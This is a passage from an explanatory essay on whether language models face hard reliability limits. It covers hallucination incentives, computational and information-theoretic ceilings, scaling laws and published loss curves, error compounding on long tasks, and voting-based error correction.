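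Another example in the OpenAI paper shows that a proven limit can disappear when the type of model changes. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model must make the same prediction for both, though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". Its error rate on the pair is therefore at least 50%, however much data it is trained on. Models that use the whole sentence don't have this limit.

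### Why the guessing continues

Even if later training can remove these errors, many remain. OpenAI argues that this is because most tests reward guessing. When a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of ten popular tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave at most partial credit. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

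The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

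This part of the paper describes an incentive, which developers can change. If the paper is right about this, some of today's errors result from how people have scored the models, and those errors are weak evidence of how precise the models could be.

### Tasks that need too much computation

A model might have all the facts and still be unable to do enough computation to work out the answer. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) estimates that a model performs about *N*² × *d* arithmetic operations on an input of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, whatever the input is about. The estimate is based on self-attention, the operation that relates each token in the input to the others. In the paper's setup, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution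 to an equation.

Hartmanis and Stearns proved the time-hierarchy theorem in 1965, showing that some problems can be solved with more computing time but not with less. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt contains a task that needs on the order of *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is the size of the problem. They argue that the same limit applies to checking answers. Confirming by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest would require comparing about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, so one AI agent couldn't reliably check another's route.

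The principle is sound, since nothing can finish a computation in fewer steps than it requires, but the paper applies it too widely. It correctly says that listing every string of length *k* that can be made from *n* tokens takes exponentially many steps. It says the same of counting those strings, but the count is *n*^*k*, which takes only a few multiplications to compute. Xu and colleagues use Fibonacci numbers to show that the time needed depends on the method, since one method takes exponential time and another takes linear time.

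Another example is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, which takes about *n*³ steps by the ordinary method. But writing the matrices into the prompt takes at least 2*n*² tokens, so *N*² × *d* is at least 4*n*⁴ × *d*, which is more than *n*³. The model might still get the multiplication wrong, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must.

The limit also doesn't apply to small problems. If *n* is 100, a cubic task takes a million steps, while a model where *d* is 3,000 performs about 30 million operations on a prompt of just over 100 tokens. The definition of hallucination is also unusual, because it includes correct answers that the model reached without carrying out the full computation. Someone interested in output precision would count those as correct.

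The more basic objection, which Carlini's example illustrates, is that step-by-step reasoning lets a model do more computation by writing more tokens. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this escapes the limit, because each step is still subject to the same bound and the number of tokens allowed is far too small for many problems. The first reason is unconvincing, because every computer carries out long computations as a series of short steps. The second is a real constraint on very large problems, but it depends on how many tokens are allowed, which can change from one year to the next.

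They also accept that several models working together, or models combined with other software, can do more. An agent could hand the 20-city problem to a specialised program. Such programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities without trying every route. Some problems are too large for even the best software, but a language model is no worse off on those than any other computer or a person, and it can still report that it hasn't found the answer.

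### Information missing from the prompt

Even unlimited computing power can't recover what a prompt leaves out. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses this as a reliability ceiling:

*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

*X* is the prompt and *Y* is the output the user wants. The entropy *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* before anyone reads the prompt. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount of that uncertainty the prompt removes. It equals *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*), where *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty left after reading the prompt. *R*\* is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes, from 0 to 1.

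Suppose a user wants one of four equally likely versions of a text: long or short, in English or French. Then *H*(*Y*) = 2 bits. The prompt specifies English but not length, which leaves two options, or one bit of uncertainty, so *I*(*X*;*Y*) = 1 bit and *R*\* = 1/2. If the model asks "long or short?", the user's answer supplies the missing bit and *R*\* rises to 1.

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. A model's output depends only on the prompt and on random draws that are independent of what the user wants, so it can't carry more information about *Y* than the prompt does, however large the model is or however much it computes.

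*R*\* is not a maximum accuracy. In the example both happen to be 50%, because the best the model can do is guess between two versions. If there had been eight equally likely versions and the prompt had again left two, *R*\* would be 2/3, but a guess would still be right only half the time. If a prompt gave no information about which of four versions to write, *R*\* would be zero, but a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

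Majumdar divides the gap between *R*\* and 1 into a resolvable part and a subjective part. The resolvable part comes from existing information that someone could supply, for instance through a clearer prompt or a search. The subjective part arises where there is no fixed answer, as when readers disagree about which poem is better. Added context can close only the resolvable part. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, both parts are zero and *R*\* is 1, if all programs that meet the same specification count as the same output. For factual questions the gap is resolvable in principle, and for creative writing some of it is permanent.

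An *R*\* of 1 means only that missing information doesn't prevent a correct answer. The task can still be hard. For example, the statement of a conjecture determines whether it is true, but finding the proof may take centuries.

Majumdar looks for signs of these ceilings in test results. On most writing tests, the best models have similar scores well below the maximum. On the mathematics tests where the best models have similar scores, those scores are nearly perfect. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the measure of saturation depends on how close the top models' scores are, and they can be close because the models share a weakness that a later model will not have. Majumdar acknowledges that *R*\* can't be observed directly. He thinks both sides are partly right in the debate about whether language models are "hitting a wall".

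### What the theorems imply about today's models

The diagonal argument applies as much to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, as to a frontier model. It also applies equally to the two OpenAI models compared earlier, although the newer one gave far fewer wrong answers. The argument therefore can't show which of these systems is close to a limit.

The bound from one-off facts and the reliability ceiling are more informative, because they depend on quantities that differ between models and tasks. Applying the bound requires counting how often each fact appears in a frontier model's training data, which developers generally keep private. Even then, the result would apply only to the pretrained model, whereas people use a system with further training and often a search engine. Calculating the reliability ceiling requires the probability of every output that users might want, and Majumdar describes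 estimating *R*\* as an open problem.

The theorems support a version of the endpoint argument's second step, that imitation has a best possible level, at least for obscure facts recalled from memory and for requests that leave something out. They provide no evidence for the third step, that the latest models are close to that level. For proofs and fully specified code, where the prompt contains all the necessary information, the reliability ceiling allows a perfect score.

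## How close are models to the limit of what they can predict?

The endpoint argument depends on evidence that the latest models are near the best level imitation allows. Pretraining is the natural place to look because developers can measure a model's error in predicting text, and that error has a lower limit. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that AI companies usually keep secret. These measurements show large recent gains, but nobody knows where the limit is.

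### Loss, perplexity and entropy

To calculate the cross-entropy loss, a developer takes text the model hasn't seen and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 100% adds nothing to the total, one at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 1% adds 4.61.

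Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so people also call the loss log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Suppose half of all texts that begin "I wrote a" continue with "letter" and half with "book". A predictor that gives each word 50% has a loss of 0.693, and no predictor can do better on average. A model that gives "letter" 80% and "book" 20% has a loss of 0.916. The extra 0.223 comes from the model's own error, and more training could remove it. The remaining 0.693 is the irreducible entropy, which comes from the text. In general,

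cross-entropy loss = irreducible entropy + the model's own error

For real text, developers can measure only the total loss, not how much of it comes from the model's errors and how much from the text's unpredictability. A loss of 0.916 could come from a poor model of predictable text or a perfect model of unpredictable text. The split is known in this example only because the text is invented.

A model that predicted human writing as well as possible would still give some wrong answers, because it would make people's mistakes as often as people do.

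### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data or compute (the calculation used in training). Each relationship was a power law, meaning that multiplying any one of them by a fixed factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

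That law has no floor, so it implies that enough compute would reduce the loss to zero, which is impossible for real text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a version with a floor, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models. In simplified form it is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^*α*

*L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and *E* is the irreducible entropy. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and *α* from the losses of models they have trained. The larger *α* is, the faster the removable part of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The full law has separate terms for parameters and data. Majumdar derives it as a special case of a more general law, in which the scarcer of the two resources limits performance.

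You might hope to find the floor by fitting this formula to real measurements. The trouble is that very different floors can fit almost equally well. These two invented curves start at the same point:

| Compute, relative to the start | Loss with no floor (*α* = 0.05) | Loss with a floor of 0.5 (*α* = 0.115) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| 1 million | 0.501 | 0.602 |
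| 1 trillion | 0.251 | 0.521 |

The curves stay within 0.01 of each other over the first hundredfold increase in compute. Real studies use many models over a wider range, which helps, but they still have to extrapolate a long way to estimate the floor.

### Ten billion times the compute

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) makes the best-known pessimistic argument from scaling laws. It argues that making models larger can't realistically make them as reliable as science requires. If error is proportional to compute to the power −0.1, cutting it to a tenth takes ten billion times as much compute. A Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, needs only 100 times as much work for the same improvement, and scientists already consider that slow.

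The arithmetic is correct, but 0.1 is higher than the exponents the 2020 study found, which were 0.095 for data, 0.075 for parameters and 0.05 for compute. With an exponent of 0.05, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10²⁰ times the compute.

The calculation uses the scaling law without a floor, though. A tenth of GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 would be about 0.09, and if the floor is higher than that, no amount of compute can reduce the loss that far.

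A model also doesn't need anything close to a tenfold cut in loss to become much more capable. In OpenAI's figures, described below, the loss is about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics, a fall of about 17%. Even with the least favourable exponent, 0.05, a fall of that size would take only about 38 times the compute. This estimate is rough because the 2020 team fitted its law to different text.

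The weakest step in Coveney and Succi's argument is treating loss as equivalent to error. They acknowledge that this is "not entirely correct", because slightly mispredicting the next word often doesn't matter. But they expect the difference to disappear when models do quantitative scientific and mathematical work.

A small fall in a model's loss can come with a large drop in factual errors or with none. Suppose the only token that matters in a 100-token passage is the melting point of a metal. If the model raises the probability of the correct value from 10% to 99% and its other predictions stay the same, its average loss over the passage falls by 0.023. For a model with a loss of 0.9, that is an improvement of about 2.5%, but the chance of a wrong value falls from 90% to 1%. Slightly better guesses about wording could lower the loss by the same amount without reducing factual mistakes.

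Coveney and Succi cited GPT-4.5 as evidence of diminishing returns, because it relied on size and made no substantial gains in mathematics or science. Models have since become much better at mathematics, but largely through reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. Coveney and Succi explicitly exclude reasoning models from their analysis, though they doubt that systems built from language models will escape the problem. Their calculation is best understood as an argument about pretraining ever larger models by the same method.

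### Does the floor change the calculation?

Some critics replied that the exponents look small only because the 2020 law leaves out the floor. With a floor, the exponent for the removable part of the loss is about 1/3. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, accept that there may be a floor but point out that once the removable part is small compared with the floor, the total loss barely falls, however fast the removable part shrinks.

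By the paper's calculation, a floor that is 10% of the starting loss makes up more than half of the total loss after resources have grown 729-fold, and a floor of 1% does so after about a million-fold growth. Modern models are well past both points, so on this view the small exponents are the ones that matter in practice.

This is true of the total loss, but the total includes unpredictability that no model can remove. The rest of the loss shows how much a model can still improve. With an exponent of 1/3, cutting that part to a tenth takes 1,000 times the resources. If that applies to both parameters and data, and compute grows with the product of the two, it takes a million times the compute, which is still an enormous increase but 10,000 times smaller than ten billion.

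Succi and colleagues also use a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan to explain why the exponents are small. The theory treats the data as points in a space with *d* independent directions, and a model as *N* flat patches that approximate a smooth surface over that space. The width of a patch shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*), and the squared error shrinks as the fourth power of the width, which gives an exponent of 4/*d*. The exponent is smaller when *d* is larger because it takes more patches to cover a space with more directions. If *d* is about 100, the exponent is about 0.04.

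Succi and colleagues conclude from this that any dataset with *d* above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. That doesn't follow, because they introduce 4/*d* as a lower bound on the exponent. If *d* is 100, for example, the exponent must be at least 0.04, but it could still be 0.3.

They acknowledge that the scaling laws show no formal wall, because more resources still lower the loss. They object that the energy required is unsustainable, and they recommend models that incorporate more knowledge of physics. They are arguing against relying on scale, which leaves open how good the outputs of a different kind of model could be.

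### Better training methods

A scaling law describes how loss changes when developers add resources to a given training method. A better method can reach the same loss with less compute.

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which Anthropic published on 4 December, says that better algorithms have become the main source of growth in capability, according to a Chinese news report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations in 2025 to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. Those Claude models were stronger than GPT-5 but took less than a tenth of the compute that the old trend implied for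 it.

The number of operations in one training run is a poor guide to how good the resulting model will be. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning.

The slowdown in pretraining before 2026 also had practical causes. Transformer reports an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which the company also needed to serve users and run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to improve models, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

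Something similar may explain the trouble the press reported at Anthropic in late 2024. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said that Anthropic's large Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well, but that the company had used it to generate training data for the smaller, cheaper-to-run Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. If so, Anthropic held Opus back for commercial reasons, and its absence isn't evidence of a limit.

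### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the company's loss figures in a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted AI companies to agree on limits to development based partly on loss, and to pass each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The post gives some of the figures below, and 机器之心 gives the more exact ones.

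| Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

Pachocki links these levels to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, models became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

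The loss hardly changed for most of the period. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The loss then fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.76 within about a year. OpenAI attributes the faster progress mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

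Anthropic's curve has a similar shape. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. By April 2026 the loss was 0.250, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company tests on its own data and in its own units.

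OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling again after staying flat for nearly three years. At the end of 2025, someone looking only at OpenAI's loss could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had reached its floor.

Loss is an average per token, so even the small recent differences add up over a passage. The unreleased OpenAI model's loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so it gives the actual text of a typical 100-token passage about 18 times as much probability.

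### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code. Pachocki chose this because the company relies on it most, but he accepts that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. A newer model could also do better because it was trained on more similar code, without predicting other text any better. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

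OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* explains that a different vocabulary can change perplexity by itself. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and a loss of 0.91 per token, or 91 in total. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 95 tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total stays at 91 but the loss per token rises to 0.96. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens, so the change may have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is unlikely to explain the much larger fall in 2026.

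With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same data with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said this was close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A second company has therefore reached a much lower loss than GPT-4's, which makes it less likely that the improvement reflects a peculiarity of OpenAI's training. Anthropic's curve is further evidence, because it also fell steeply in 2026 and comes from different data. Suleyman suggested comparing models from companies with different tokenizers by their loss per byte of text instead of per token.

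Even a perfect measurement of loss wouldn't measure accuracy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. A simple example shows why. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two tokens, one right and one wrong:

- Model A always gives the right token a probability of 51%. It ranks the right token first every time, and its loss is 0.67.
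- Model B gives the right token 99% nine times out of ten and 30% the other time. It ranks the wrong token first once in ten times, but its loss is only 0.13.

If both models always output their most likely token, Model B makes more mistakes despite its much lower loss. In practice, models with lower loss have usually given better answers, at least when the difference in loss is large. Mowshowitz cautions that this is a correlation between things that have all improved over time, so it doesn't show how much of the new mathematical ability came from the lower loss.

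### Similar loss, different ability

The clearest evidence that loss is an incomplete measure comes from models with nearly the same loss and very different abilities. Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
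| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 came largely from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A rule that stopped development at a certain loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. This is one of Kaplan's objections to using loss as a limit. Pachocki accepts the basic point and lists it among the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

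Pretraining still mattered, since GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than GPT-4o, scored 10 points higher when both answered without long reasoning. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, loss can't measure what developers add afterwards.

Those additions drove much of the progress while loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI also found that from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the best score rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. OpenAI's loss barely moved for most of this period.

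Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could have limits of their own, but a loss curve wouldn't reveal them.

### How far away is the floor?

Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know the inherent entropy of its test data. Without that number, it is hard to tell from a model's progress whether it is far from the limit of what it can predict or close to it.

Take the fall from 0.913, roughly GPT-4's level, to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. The share of removable loss that this eliminated depends on the floor:

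| Assumed floor | Removable loss at GPT-4's level | Share gone at 0.761 | Share gone at 0.732 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.913 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.413 | 37% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 0.213 | 71% | 85% |

The published figures are compatible with a loss floor of either 0.5 or 0.7. If the floor is 0.5, even OpenAI's unreleased model still has more than half of the removable loss left. If it is 0.7, that model has only 15% left.

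The measurements show that the floor can't be much above 0.732, assuming the test was fair and the model hadn't seen the data in training. If a later model reaches 0.68, that will also rule out a floor of 0.7. A long stall would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that models had reached the floor or that researchers had run short of ideas or compute, as the flat years before 2026 show.

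Pachocki adds that as models get close to the floor, the loss will fall more slowly, but each small drop will correspond to a larger leap in intelligence. He doesn't explain why in detail, but one plausible reason is that models learn easy patterns first, such as spelling, grammar and common phrases. The remaining removable loss would come increasingly from tokens that are hard to work out, such as the result of a long calculation or the line of code that fixes an obscure bug. Such tokens, like the melting point in the earlier example, are rare, so getting them right barely changes the average loss.

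If he is right, a flattening loss curve would be weak evidence that ability was flattening too. So far, the data don't clearly support him. According to 机器之心, an analysis by METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026, while the capability index had not sped up nearly as much.

Anthropic's figures also suggest this. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, the loss fell by 0.029 and the capability score rose from 140.5 to 169.9, or about 10 points for each 0.01 of loss. Between Fable 5 and the unreleased November model, the loss fell by 0.025 and the score rose to 186.3, or about 6.6 points for each 0.01. To match Pachocki's prediction, the number of points for each 0.01 would have to rise as the reductions in loss get smaller.

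This doesn't refute his prediction, because reinforcement learning contributed an unknown amount to each increase, and a point near the top of the index may represent a bigger improvement than one lower down. The prediction also applies only to models close to the floor, and today's models may still be far from it.

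## Do small errors add up until long tasks fail?

One mistake can make a long output useless, as in the earlier example of a form with 100 answers. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this into an argument against language models in general at a New York University debate in March 2023. One of his slides had the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive means that the model predicts each token from the ones before it.)

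LeCun supposed that every new token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong, however small *e* is. He concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem. The same formula applies if the steps are lines of a calculation or actions of an agent.

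### Small gains, much longer tasks

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a flawless result falls to half after about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, that takes about 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula in this direction, to ask how long a task a model can finish. If *p* is the success rate per step, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

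*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. On a test of 100 single steps, the same improvement adds less than one right answer, and most people would call that a plateau. LeCun's formula limits what a model can do at a given error rate, but it gives no reason why the error rate should stop falling.

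Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. The model then had to look up the numbers for a list of these words and add them to a running total. They searched for the longest list each model could sum correctly in one go at least 80% of the time. The values in the last column below were calculated from their results by using the formula in reverse.

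| Model | Longest list | Implied success per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, though their implied success rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. These rates are only illustrative, because a model can correct an error or add the numbers in a different order. All four models reasoned step by step before answering. Without this reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words.

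### Errors that lead to more errors

LeCun's formula assumes that each step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before. In another version of the experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models one word at a time and asked for the new total after each, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes in 15 words. If it had been 99% accurate on every word, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until the 69th word.

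Part of the cause was the growing length of the conversation. To look for another, the researchers changed a chosen share of the model's earlier answers to wrong ones and measured its accuracy on the hundredth word. The model did worse when more of its earlier answers were wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is probably because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same pattern, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

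Larger models coped better with length, and the largest were nearly perfect on the hundredth word if all their earlier answers were right. But earlier mistakes still made them more likely to make new ones. The researchers found no such effect in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier answers from the conversation helped the other models, and telling them to check their work helped less.

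So assuming that errors are independent can lead us to overestimate a model's accuracy on long tasks as well as underestimate it. The models in this experiment did worse than LeCun's formula predicts from their first answers, but a different kind of training removed the weakness that caused the extra errors.

### Sudden failure

*How Focused Are LLMs?* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a steeper decline. It tested how well five leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could repeat one simple operation many times without using tools. The tasks included replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for short strings and then collapsed, typically between 10 and 100 items. These models can process inputs thousands of times longer, so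 limits on input length don't explain the collapse.

The researchers fitted the results with

success rate = exp(−*β*₀ × *α*^(*N*−1) × *N*)

where *N* is the number of items, *β*₀ is the basic error rate per item and *α* measures how much the error rate grows as the string gets longer. If *α* is 1, errors are independent and success declines gradually. Take a basic error rate of one in a thousand:

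| Items | Success if *α* = 1 | Success if *α* = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 50 | 95% | 58% |
| 100 | 90% | practically 0% |

An *α* above 1 also suggests that splitting up a long task would help. Handling the 100 items in five separate requests of 20 would raise the success rate in the last row from almost zero to about 78%, minus any errors in combining the results. Hou and colleagues explain the collapse with a model from the physics of magnets, in which errors at different positions influence one another at random. Their model matches the shape of the collapse, but that is weak evidence that anything similar happens inside a language model.

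Counting is an even simpler test. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, a May 2026 Stanford study by Dai and Fan, tested 126 versions of language models by showing them a row of identical letters and asking how many there were. The rows started at about 32 letters, and a model moved on to longer ones if its answers were off by less than 5% of the row's length on average over 16 attempts. Every model eventually failed, on rows far shorter than the longest text it could accept.

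The models counted exactly up to some length, then jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from those numbers. This doesn't look like small errors adding up, because a model that sometimes skipped a letter would be off by only a few on a long row. Dai and Fan examined the internal activity of one open model, Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 letters. They could read the count along a single direction in that activity up to that point, but the pattern vanished beyond it. They compare this to counting on fingers and running out of them.

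Although models that reasoned before answering succeeded in the running-total experiment, here they used several times as many tokens and gained little or nothing. Dai and Fan conclude that language models don't reliably follow rules and that more size, training and reasoning won't be enough to fix this. The first conclusion is fair for models working without tools, but the second is harder to accept because newer models often counted further than older ones. Dai and Fan also switched off tools, and a model that can run code could count the letters with a single line.

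### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

LeCun also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of these errors. Then only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the task length at which the chance of success falls to 50% rises from 69 steps to 693.

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed. In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. Several copies of a component do the same job, and another component passes on whatever most of them output. These voting components can fail too, so the machine repeats the vote at many points to stop errors from building up. This can keep the machine's overall error rate low if each component fails rarely enough. Today's computers, networks and memory chips also rely on error correction,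 though usually with methods that need less redundancy than simple copying.

Suppose three models answer a question independently, and each is wrong 1% of the time. The majority can be wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That probability is about 0.03% per step, and lower if the two wrong models give different answers. With three times the work per step, the task length at which half of attempts succeed rises from 69 steps to about 2,300.

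The calculation assumes that the models make errors independently. If one error in ten is a misconception that all three models share, they will all be wrong together on 0.1% of questions, and voting can't bring the error rate below that. If every error is shared, voting doesn't help at all. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 failed one of Andrikopoulos's programming tasks in all five runs by making the same mistake, so a vote among those runs would have chosen that mistake.

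### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that applies this kind of voting to every step of a long task. The team, mostly from Cognizant AI Lab, tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle Marcus had cited against language models. The solver may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one, so moving a stack of *D* discs to another peg takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves. Reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six discs and failed completely with a few more. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

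Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the position after it. The system asked for several answers to each step and accepted one as soon as it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is one competing wrong answer, the accepted answer is right with probability

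1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

For independent errors at a rate of one in a thousand, about the rate in this experiment, the formula gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The researchers used a lead of three votes. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task would need few extra votes per step. They also didn't need a frontier model. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Of the proprietary models they compared, it was by far the cheapest way to get the reliability they wanted. They estimated that an open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost even less, but they found its hosting service less dependable than OpenAI's.

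Correlated errors were the main danger. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and asked the model again. If errors were independent, they expected the first two votes to both be wrong on one or two steps at most. When they kept the long and badly formatted answers, both votes were wrong far more often. Even with the filter, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

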